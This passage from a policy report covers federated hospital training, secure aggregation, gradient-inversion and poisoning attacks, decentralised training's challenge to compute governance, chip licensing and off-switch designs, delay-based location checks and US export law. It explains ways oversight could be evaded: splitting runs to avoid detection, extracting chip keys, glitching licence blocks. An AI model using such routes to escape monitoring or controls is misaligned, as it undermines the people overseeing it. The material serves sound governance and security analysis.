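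The hospital's checking software needs only the request, the token, the time and its stored public keys, so it doesn't have to contact a central service. It always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so an auditor can repeat the check later. Fenoglio and Treleaven leave the hospital's other systems to handle anything that depends on changing local facts, such as whether patients have consented and how many jobs the coordinator has already run.

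Their design also requires a coordinator with permission to train on the data to get separate permission to export the finished model or ask it for predictions. In an example from electronic trading, they tie the token to a hash of the program, its settings and any weights. The hospitals should do the same, because permission to "train" would otherwise cover any training program the coordinator chose to send.

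Fenoglio and Treleaven tested the checks on MNIST, a toy dataset of handwritten digits. The digits stood in for medical scans, and groups such as odd and even numbers stood in for groups of patients. Two hospital administrators had to approve the federation before it became active. The software then admitted a matching request and rejected requests with the wrong purpose, the wrong patient group or the wrong private key.

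The test shows that the logic works, but it doesn't measure speed under a heavy load. The prototype keeps its signing keys on an ordinary disk instead of in an HSM. A token works for every active federation, though the paper describes how to tie it to one. The prototype also can't cancel an individual token before it expires. If someone stole the coordinator's key on 2 February, the French hospital would have to either shut down the service or replace its own signing key, which would cancel all its tokens. Tokens that expire after a day would limit the damage.

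A valid token doesn't protect the data after admission from an approved program that is badly written, or from a hospital that releases the program's output unchecked.

### Combining the updates

The most common way to combine updates is a weighted average, in which hospitals with more records count for more. *FedMann* uses this formula:

w(new) = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

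Here *K* is the number of sites, n₁ is the number of training records at the first site, and w₁ is the value of one weight after training there. The coordinator repeats the calculation for every weight in the model. Suppose that for one weight, training gives 0.2 in Poland, 0.4 in France and 0.5 in Germany:

(1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.4 + 6,000 × 0.5) / 10,000 = (200 + 1,200 + 3,000) / 10,000 = 0.44

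A plain average would give about 0.37. The weighted average makes better use of the data, but it gives the German hospital 60% of the influence. If a disease looks different in Polish patients, the result could barely reflect that difference.

Transferring model updates can take hours. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, or 112 gigabits. A hospital with a 1 gigabit per second connection needs 112 seconds to send an update of that size and another 112 to receive the new version. Over 50 rounds, this takes a little more than three hours. If the coordinator's connection is no faster, it needs 336 seconds to receive all three updates. The 400 GB referral model would take 53 minutes in each direction, every round.

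Adapters make these updates much smaller. A common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and represents the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 in total, or 256 times fewer. If every table shrank this much, the 14 GB update would become about 55 MB and take less than half a second to send. The US National Cancer Institute is funding four centres to use this method with MedGemma, a medical model from Google. According to NCI's *Federated Learning* (2026), the aim is to match cancer patients with clinical trials while their data stay local.

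Averaging adapters can give the wrong result if the coordinator averages their two thin tables separately. Suppose two hospitals of equal size represent their changes as 1 × 1 and 3 × 3. The changes are 1 and 9, so their average is 5, but averaging the tables separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. The hospitals can avoid this error by keeping one of the two tables fixed and training only the other.

Sites can send fewer updates by training for longer between rounds, but their models then drift apart. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes three hospitals that trained a model to outline damage in brain scans. When they tried more local training in each round, performance dropped abruptly. Slow sites also delay training. According to the review *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, experiments in one skin-cancer federation took several days because the images were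 large and the sites' computers differed in speed.

### Hiding each hospital's update

The coordinator needs the total of the updates but doesn't have to see each one. With secure aggregation, the hospitals add random numbers to their updates, and these numbers cancel out when the coordinator sums the updates.

In the example, the three hospitals contribute 200, 1,200 and 3,000 to the total. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. The Polish and French hospitals choose 700, the Polish and German hospitals 450, and the French and German hospitals 900.

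| Hospital | True contribution | Random numbers | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 200 | + 700 + 450 | 1,350 |
| French | 1,200 | − 700 + 900 | 1,400 |
| German | 3,000 | − 450 − 900 | 1,650 |
| Total | 4,400 | 0 | 4,400 |

The coordinator divides 4,400 by 10,000 and gets 0.44, as before. Real systems use a fresh random number for every weight and let the sums wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. This way, a masked value reveals nothing about the true one.

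If the German hospital's connection fails after the others have sent their values, the coordinator is left with 2,750 instead of 1,400. Many protocols use Shamir's method to give the other sites shares of each secret in advance, so that they can help remove the leftover random numbers. A dishonest coordinator can exploit this by pretending that hospitals have dropped out until only one update is left. The hospitals' software therefore has to withhold its shares when too few sites remain.

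With only three hospitals, the safe minimum is all three. If two remain, either one can subtract its own update from the total and read the other's. Even with all three present, the French and Polish hospitals could together find the German update by subtracting their own updates from the total (4,400 − 1,200 − 200 = 3,000). Secure aggregation protects individual updates much better with 30 hospitals than with three.

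### What updates and statistics reveal

Updates need to be hidden because they can reveal the training data. Suppose a small model predicts the urgency of a referral by multiplying the patient's age by one weight and their blood pressure by another, then adding a constant. When it trains on one patient, the correction to the first weight is the model's error times the age, the correction to the second is the error times the blood pressure, and the correction to the constant is the error itself. If the hospital sends corrections of 31, 75 and 0.5, anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and learn that the patient is 62 years old with a blood pressure of 150.

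Large models and batches of many patients mix these corrections together, and researchers disagree about how much harder this makes them to separate. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examined attacks that start with a made-up image and adjust it until it would produce the observed update. It concluded that such attacks are unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, realistic systems, even when the site trains on one image at a time.

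A year later, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reported a far more effective attack of a different kind. It solves for the images directly, using a method from codes that recover lost data. The method solves an equation with one unknown, subtracts the answer from the other equations, and repeats as more of them are left with one unknown. An attacker who only watched the updates recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks of this type recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker could alter the model.

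The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks, but the older study's reassurance does not extend to the newer attack. That attack uses the correction from a single batch, while the hospitals would send an adapter after many training steps, which should make recovery harder. Neither study covers language models. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that updates to language models can expose sensitive text, and that leaks can build up over several rounds. The hospitals should treat each update as confidential patient data unless their own tests show otherwise. To test this, they can add a fictional patient to the training records, then have a specialist try to recover the patient's name from the update or get the finished model to repeat it.

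Differential privacy gives a more formal protection. The hospital limits how much any one patient can change the update, then adds enough random noise to hide that patient's effect. This reduces accuracy, most of all for small hospitals. Noise of 30 in the example's totals would move the German value by 0.005 and the Polish value by 0.03.

Statistics can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many kidney patients the German hospital referred in May and gets 41, then asks for the same number without Herr Brandt's village and gets 40. The researcher now knows that one of those patients came from the village. Refusing to release counts below ten wouldn't prevent this, because both answers are above ten. The hospital also has to compare each question with earlier ones, or add noise to its answers.

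### Poisoned updates and a powerful coordinator

A hospital, or someone who has broken into it, can also send a false update. If the Polish hospital reports 5.0 instead of 0.2, the average more than doubles, from 0.44 to 0.92. The hospital can also lie about how many records it has. If it reports 0.2 but claims 60,000 records, the average falls to about 0.23.

The coordinator can fix the record counts in advance and reject values outside an agreed range. If the range is 0 to 1, the Polish hospital can raise the average to at most 0.52. But secure aggregation hides the values the coordinator would need to check. One solution is for each hospital to attach a cryptographic proof that its update is within the range. Another is to combine the updates inside a TEE, which can inspect each one and release only the average.

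Neither method catches an attacker who stays within the range and teaches the model to favour one private clinic. Each hospital should therefore test every new adapter on referrals kept out of training, and compare the clinics the model recommends with those the doctors chose. It should also keep earlier versions of the adapter so that it can revert to them.

The coordinator may be the greater risk, since it chooses the program, decides whose updates to include and sends out the result. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks that suppress some updates to manipulate the joint model or isolate one participant's contribution. A coordinator can also have its own commercial interests. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, the drug developer Eli Lilly lets other firms use some of its AI tools through its TuneLab platform and in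 return trains the models on their data, an exchange that can benefit both sides.

The hospitals can check the coordinator's arithmetic without giving up secure aggregation. The coordinator sends all three hospitals the masked values 1,350, 1,400 and 1,650, and each hospital adds them itself. Each hospital then compares the hash of the resulting adapter with the hash of the adapter it received. If the coordinator left out an update or sent the hospitals different adapters, the hashes won't match.

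### What each hospital can veto

Federation gives a hospital firm control over its own records and much weaker control over the joint model:

| Decision | Can one hospital refuse? | What a refusal leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Run a job on its records | Yes, by rejecting the request | The others can continue without it |
| Release an update or statistic | Yes, in every round | What it released earlier |
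| Use the new adapter on its patients | Yes | The others can use it |
| Add a fourth hospital or change the averaging rule | Only if the rules require every hospital's signature | Without that rule, the others go ahead |
| Give the finished adapter to an outsider | Only while a key or contract prevents it | Any readable copy that someone already has |

Hospitals that want the last two vetoes have to build them in before the first round. For example, their machines could reject any job whose list of participants and rules doesn't have all three signatures. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* recommends deciding in advance who may start training, who approves updates and who responds to security problems.

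As with a quorum of key holders, requiring everyone's agreement makes the project less reliable. If each hospital is independently available for 98% of rounds, all three are available for only 94.1%.

### Results from medicine and drug discovery

Drug companies have some of the strongest results so far. Five of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, jointly trained OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules bind to them. They used 20,167 private structures, and each company kept its own structures on its own systems. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports a test on 1,056 structures new to the model. The share of drug-like molecules it placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of where molecules meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The training took less than ten weeks, according to Apheris'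 *A new operational standard for industrial federation*.

Apheris sells the platform that the companies used. Its figures also compare the model before and after joint training, so they don't show how much each company gained over training on its own structures. An older project, MELLODDY, made that comparison. Ten drug companies trained a model on more than 2.6 billion private measurements of how compounds behave. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports modest improvements for all ten. On two measures, joint training closed 4% and 2% of the gap between the companies' own models and a perfect score. A model that scored 0.70 out of 1 would rise to about 0.71 with the larger gain.

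The Cancer AI Alliance connects four large American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Dana-Farber puts their combined data at over 1 million patients. The alliance spent a year building its platform and then started eight pilot projects. One aims to predict which patients need early radiation to protect their bones. Each centre trains a model on about 70% of its data and tests it on the rest. When Fred Hutch (2026) described the project in March, it had no results yet, and its leader hoped to have a model running within months.

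Another pilot is closer to federated analysis. Researchers type a question in ordinary English, and AI agents write and run the code to answer it. The tool has produced a survival curve for lung-cancer patients from all four centres' data, covering almost 140 months. Because the code is written only after someone asks a question, a site can't approve its hash in advance. Instead, the site has to limit what any such program can do and check its output. The end of a survival curve needs particular care because it is often based on only a few patients, and each step down can represent one person's death.

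Small hospitals usually gain most from joining a federation. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Most of the substantial improvements were in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A small neural network improved by 0.06 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a simpler statistical model barely changed. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* found that federated models for 22,234 patients at six sites performed almost as well as models trained on pooled data.

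Some sites gain nothing from federated training or are left worse off. In *FedMann*, the joint model did about as well as each centre's own. In the multiple sclerosis project, later rounds improved the model at some hospitals and made it worse at others. The system kept only the weights from the last of its 50 rounds, so no hospital could go back to an earlier round that suited it better. In the running example, the German hospital has most of the data and probably the least to gain, so the others may have to offer it something else to stay.

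### When nobody can see the whole training run

The same methods can make AI training harder to govern. Many proposals for controlling dangerous AI assume that training a leading model needs a huge data centre, which inspectors can find and a government can shut down. If developers can spread the work across many smaller sites, these proposals become less effective. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that such runs could be harder to detect and stop, and that developers could split them up to stay below legal thresholds. It also describes benefits, including access to private data and less concentration of power.

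Some developers welcome the change. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a way for networks of smaller groups to train capable models, and says that decentralised training "attacks this bottleneck directly", where the bottleneck is the computing power that regulators hope to control.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer model to estimate that a determined developer could exceed the thresholds in current laws without using any site large enough to need registration under existing proposals. Training this way would waste a lot of computing power, and the estimates go far beyond what anyone has shown in public. The largest published run of the type Rahman studied, which produced a model with 72.7 billion weights, used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic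 risk.

Monitoring by cloud companies may also become less reliable. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but notes that accuracy falls when training runs across several providers. Rahman recommends registers of AI chips, whistleblower programmes and inspections. A register is especially useful because a scattered run is less efficient and so needs more chips in total.

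The three hospitals don't pose this problem, since they are training a small adapter under a contract that names every participant. For larger federations, a regulator could count the computation of the whole run instead of each site's share, and require the coordinator to keep a signed record of every round. That would work for organisations that want to comply, but the regulator would still have to find those that don't. Closing one site wouldn't stop a run if the system was built to continue when sites drop out. Similarly, if a run needed the approval of several governments, one of them couldn't stop it by closing the sites in its own country if the run could continue without them.

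The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would keep the most capable models out of such arrangements by confining every system that can directly access the weights to an isolated network, called a weight enclave, inside a single building. A laboratory could have several enclaves but couldn't connect them directly. Anything too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a hard drive. The draft accepts that training across distant sites may prove infeasible as a result. It mentions one speculative exception, in which sites exchange updates once a day by courier.

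This conflict is hard to avoid because a full update is as large as the model, so a connection fast enough to carry updates can carry stolen weights at the same speed. Under the earlier example of a 100 MB daily limit, sending one 14 GB update would take 140 days. A 55 MB adapter would fit within one day's limit, so small adjustments might still be possible.

Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance connections as an open question and ask for evidence. They don't know whether even several encryption devices in a row could keep out the most capable states. If the rule stays and training remains in one building, there will be fewer places for thieves to attack and for inspectors to visit. But only the company and government that control the building will be able to stop the training, because a partner abroad will have no cluster of its own to withdraw.

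## Building licences and location checks into AI chips

A government could influence a training run, even without a cluster to withdraw from it, if the chips needed its permission to work. Attested key release can't provide this influence, because it protects one developer's weights and the same machines will run any other model their owner loads. A chip licence would apply to every model, but nobody has yet built an AI chip that needs one. Location checks are more developed, and US law may soon require some form of them for AI chips sold abroad.

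### How a chip would check a licence

In an example using the toy RSA key from earlier, the factory builds the public key, 3 and 33, into the chip's wiring, where no update can change it. A licensing authority keeps the private key, 7, in an HSM.

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero and picks a random nonce, say 4.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authority.
3. If the authority agrees, it raises 4 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the licence.
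4. The chip raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches its nonce, so it adds 100 units to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance runs low, the chip picks a new nonce, say 5, and the owner asks again.
6. If no licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops at zero.

An owner who tries the old licence again fails, because 16 still gives 4 and the chip now expects 5. Real nonces are much longer. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses 128 bits and estimates the chance that a new nonce repeats an old one at about 10⁻²⁵, after five years of licences for a million chips. (Petrie's own inputs give a number ten times smaller, which makes no practical difference.)

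The chip's licence has to expire on its own because the people an "off" command is meant to stop could block the command by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room.

In Petrie's design, a licence allows a chip to do a set amount of work, so a licence that covers a week at full load lasts ten weeks in a chip that is busy a tenth of the time. The authority should therefore limit how much allowance a chip can store. Otherwise, an owner could save up a year's worth before starting something the authority would have refused.

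### Three designs

RAND researchers proposed offline licensing in 2024. The chip doesn't have to be online, because its owner can fetch the licence on another computer and transfer it to the chip. Without a valid licence, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed it can still start up, save unfinished work and load a new licence, but generating a referral letter, which normally takes 30 seconds, would take 50 minutes. However, 100,000 unlicensed chips could together do as much arithmetic as 1,000 licensed ones.

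Petrie's design of September 2025 stops the chip completely. An earlier Petrie proposal put the check in firmware on security hardware that chips already have, which is the quickest option but gives a skilled attacker a single point to defeat. The newer design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. Each also does one small job that the chip can't work without, such as sending a packet of data left or right. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

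The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Having many blocks helps only if they fail separately. An ion beam can rewire only one block at a time, and most such tools can't resolve the tiny features on the most advanced chips. But a design mistake or a well-timed dip in the supply voltage could affect all 10,000 identical blocks at once. Petrie proposes varying the timing of the checks, adding circuits that detect voltage glitches, and using several kinds of block on each chip.

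This month's cryptographic warnings seem to strengthen the case for using different kinds of block in each chip. The main block relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and its public key is permanent. If someone learned to forge those signatures, nobody could repair the chips already sold. A chip that also had quantum-resistant blocks would stay locked, because every block controls something essential.

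One of the alternatives uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each month the block selects 50 of them at random, and a valid licence must contain their values. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. About 25 of the next 50 are still unknown, which leaves 2²⁵ (roughly 34 million) possible combinations. If the block takes a second to check each guess, trying them all on one block takes about a year.

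*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It puts the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. All data to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can enforce detailed rules. For example, it could stop a training run at a set amount of computation unless the developer has tested the model. It could also prove to another country that a run stayed below a limit without revealing exactly how much computation it used.

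If someone tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs these proofs. The owner can also choose a version that blows tiny fuses and ruins the AI chip. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. False alarms would still be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand misfired each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.

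The guarantee processor might also have to install a firmware update every three months and block the chip if it misses one. Whoever signs the updates would in effect be issuing three-month licences, and could change the rules with each update.

| | RAND's offline licensing | Petrie's off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule can cover | Whether the chip runs at full speed | Whether the chip runs | What the chip computes, where it is and which other chips it works with |
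| Without permission | 1% of normal performance | No operation | Whatever the rules specify, up to a full stop |
| What a cheat would look for | A way to undo the slowdown | A flaw shared by every kind of block | A way to open the enclosure without setting off the sensors, or a bug in the firmware |

### What engineers have built

Most of the parts exist separately. AI chips already hold identity keys and check signed firmware, and Petrie's block uses circuits that other engineers have published. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a signed licence. None of this amounts to a working off-switch. Petrie presents a design but no prototype, and Petrie and colleagues say that several technical problems must be solved before FlexHEG is secure enough. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to have weaker security and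 simpler rules.

Nvidia's attempt to limit how its chips were used shows how such a project can fail. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that halved their speed when they detected Ethereum mining, to keep them available to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had released software that removed it entirely. The limit depended on firmware and drivers, and the people defeating it were hobbyists and miners seeking a modest profit, whereas Petrie wants to stop a covert project with a billion-dollar budget.

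Licence circuits would also take years to develop and deploy. Aarne and colleagues estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, so if it started in January 2027, the chips would be finished between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. Deployment would take roughly another 4 years, ending between 2032 and 2035. Until then, most of the world's AI chips would have no licence circuit, and nobody can add one to a chip that has left the factory.

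### Measuring where a chip is

A location check needs less from the chip than a licence does. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with a key that only it holds and sends the signed nonce back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

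If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. In optical fibre, light travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which would put the chip within 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because someone who wanted the chip to seem closer could use a radio link, where signals travel at almost the full speed of light.

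The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. For example, a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. If it replies in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If the Kuala Lumpur chip takes 20 milliseconds to reply, it could be in Shenzhen, or the network could be busy. The landmark should therefore query the chip many times and use the fastest reply. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 150 km to the upper limit on its distance from the landmark, so chips that sign slowly need closer landmarks.

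IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends estimating a chip's location from how quickly it returns signed replies, rather than using GPS. This method is less precise but much harder to fool, because GPS signals are easy to fake. It depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts the key and puts it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer will send fast, correctly signed replies while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Attacks such as TEE.fail have already extracted keys of this kind.

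### What location checks add to export control

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers brought in over 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Estimates of the total depend on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote an October 2026 report on chip tracking from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise points out that assuming 50% of smuggling is hidden gives a very different total from assuming 90%.

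The chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and any of them can divert a shipment. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to track a chip after export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the bureau is very short of resources.

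CSET compared five ways to find a chip: visits by inspectors, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and delay-based geolocation passed. CSET then simulated over 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based geolocation. The simulation depends on CSET's assumptions, but this result doesn't depend on any single one, because it held in every scenario.

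A failed check justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a crime. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 chips and only 940 respond to the check. The other 60 may be broken, switched off, in storage or smuggled to Shenzhen. The bureau can ask the company to explain and then send an inspector to count the chips, which is how CSET would use visits. To know that 60 are unaccounted for, the bureau needs a register of who bought which chip.

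Location checks can help detect smuggling, where chips are physically moved, but they don't show who uses a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little by itself, because a chip in Singapore may serve an American firm or be part of a training cluster for a company with ties to China. The article also says that real-time tracking isn't feasible on a large scale, but a delay-based check doesn't need to be continuous. A weekly check would reveal that a server had left the country.

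### American law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory, but it isn't law yet. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the act and two other bills on chip exports, and that Congress was likely to pass the defence bill within days.

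The act demands less than its name suggests, because an exporter might comply without changing the chip at all. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out the version that the act's sponsor offered to the House in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, to allow reliable checks on whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be a regular on-site audit, a statement from an American company that keeps control of the chips, or a delay-based location check. Exporters should check the December text, which will bind them if it becomes law.

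Huizenga's version says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a rule that disables a chip outside a set area) or new hardware for checking location. This wording limits how officials may read the act, but doesn't stop a chip maker from adding a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page in favour of the bill, overstates the wording by describing it as an explicit ban on kill switches. The bill also tells the department to report after two years on ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and lets it require stronger mechanisms later.

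The act covers exports to every foreign country, although the department could set lighter rules for some. If the French hospital in the running example bought new AI servers in 2028, the American government could keep a record listing their location and the hospital as their user. The rules would have to take account of countries' data localisation and privacy laws.

Enforcement would probably rely on the exporters. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier version of the bill would require ten extra full-time staff and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people can write rules and follow up leads, but they can't visit every data centre that imports American chips.

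Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and covers remote use of chips. It requires an export licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The official text applies wherever the data centre is, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centres in those countries.

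According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked sites. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. It also requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

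With these paper licences, the chip checks nothing, and the data centre has to find out who owns its customers. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced, along with the export classification for model weights.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. However, the customer runs it, so a smuggler can leave it switched off. It most closely resembles the inventory software that CSET judged insecure.

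Nvidia's public and private positions may differ. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) cites an interview in which Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, recalled Nvidia's staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the act to pass and has no written or public confirmation from Nvidia. In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

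Nvidia has objected more bluntly to switching chips off, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip of 1993, an American telephone-encryption chip with a spare key for the government, which failed after a researcher found a way around the government's access. This objection applies much more to licences and off-switches than to a location check, which can't stop a chip from working.

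### Who should hold the licence key

Petrie leaves open who should decide which chips get a licence, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set FlexHEG's rules. Who makes these decisions matters more than the circuit design, because the same chip could help enforce a treaty or give one country control over other countries' computers.

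The United States could make licences a condition of export on its own, because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad. But buyers would notice, as China did when American lawmakers had only proposed tracking chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. If the US government held the licence key, an order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June could stop every model on the hospitals' machines, including the openly available one they keep as a substitute.

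Chip makers could start issuing licences sooner than anyone else, since they already sign their chips' firmware. But a maker's home government can give it orders, so this arrangement may give that government control over the chips. The maker would also have a commercial motive to abuse the key. It could stop renewing licences for five-year-old chips to sell new ones.

Requiring a quorum of governments to sign licences would answer the complaint that one country controls everything. Signing would be the easy part, because with threshold signing the chip would need only one public key. But the governments couldn't approve licences one at a time. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which would require 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The governments would instead have to agree on a policy and let HSMs issue licences under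 it, as the developer in the running example does with its weights. Control over licensing would then depend mostly on the rule for changing the policy.

The number of signatures required is a political choice. If any three of five governments can approve a licence, three allies can ignore the other two. A government that fears this will ask for a veto, and if all five have one, any of them can stop every licensed chip in the world. Petrie and colleagues suggest a narrower use, in which several states must approve large new training runs. Ansari classes this idea as speculative.

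The governments would also have to trust the factory. Whoever makes the chip could wire in a second public key, and the holder of its private half could then issue licences without asking anyone. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If 1% of the chips had a hidden key, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only a few dozen chips in a million had it, the inspectors would almost certainly miss them, but so few chips couldn't support a large secret training run.

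### Objections to remote disablement

Many countries would refuse to run their hospitals, banks or armies on chips that need foreign permission. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the milder question of whether measures like those in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology. One response is to guarantee some uses permanently. FlexHEG's rules could protect certain workloads from ever being switched off, or could apply only to large clusters. The three hospitals, with 50 machines each, would then probably never need to renew a licence.

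If nobody can revoke that guarantee, it also protects a dangerous model that fits within the permitted workload, and I see no way around this.

 Stolen weights running on 50 machines would be as safe from interference as the referral agent.

A licensing authority could also abuse its power by refusing licences, without giving a reason, to a data centre used by a political opponent or a critical newspaper. Petrie's goal is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, copy data or alter results. The circuit can help prevent copying and alteration, because a licence carries no instructions beyond permission to run, but it can't detect an unfair refusal. Guarding against unfair refusals would require published rules, a public log of every refusal and a court that can order the authority to sign a licence.

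Security specialists worry most about relying on one key to license so many chips. A thief who copied it could license any chip that trusts it, and someone who destroyed every copy would eventually stop all those chips permanently. Petrie recommends HSMs, a quorum, backups in several places and a different key for each batch of chips, so that a stolen key could license only one batch.

Supporters can fairly reply that an expiring licence is safer than a kill switch triggered by a command, since there is no "off" message for a hacker to forge. A hacker could still attack the licensing service and wait for the licences to expire. Petrie would issue licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by satellite or by hand. But in this design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If the Polish hospital had a power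 cut while the licensing service was down, its chips wouldn't restart, even with six days left on their licences. Storing the allowance permanently would fix this, but attackers could then try to tamper with it.

### When a signatory doesn't answer

Requiring a quorum of governments creates another problem that better circuits can't solve. Suppose four of five governments have to approve the licensing policy each month. One has just had a coup and a cyberattack has cut off another, so only three signatures arrive. The chips can't detect whether the missing governments refused, forgot or never received the request.

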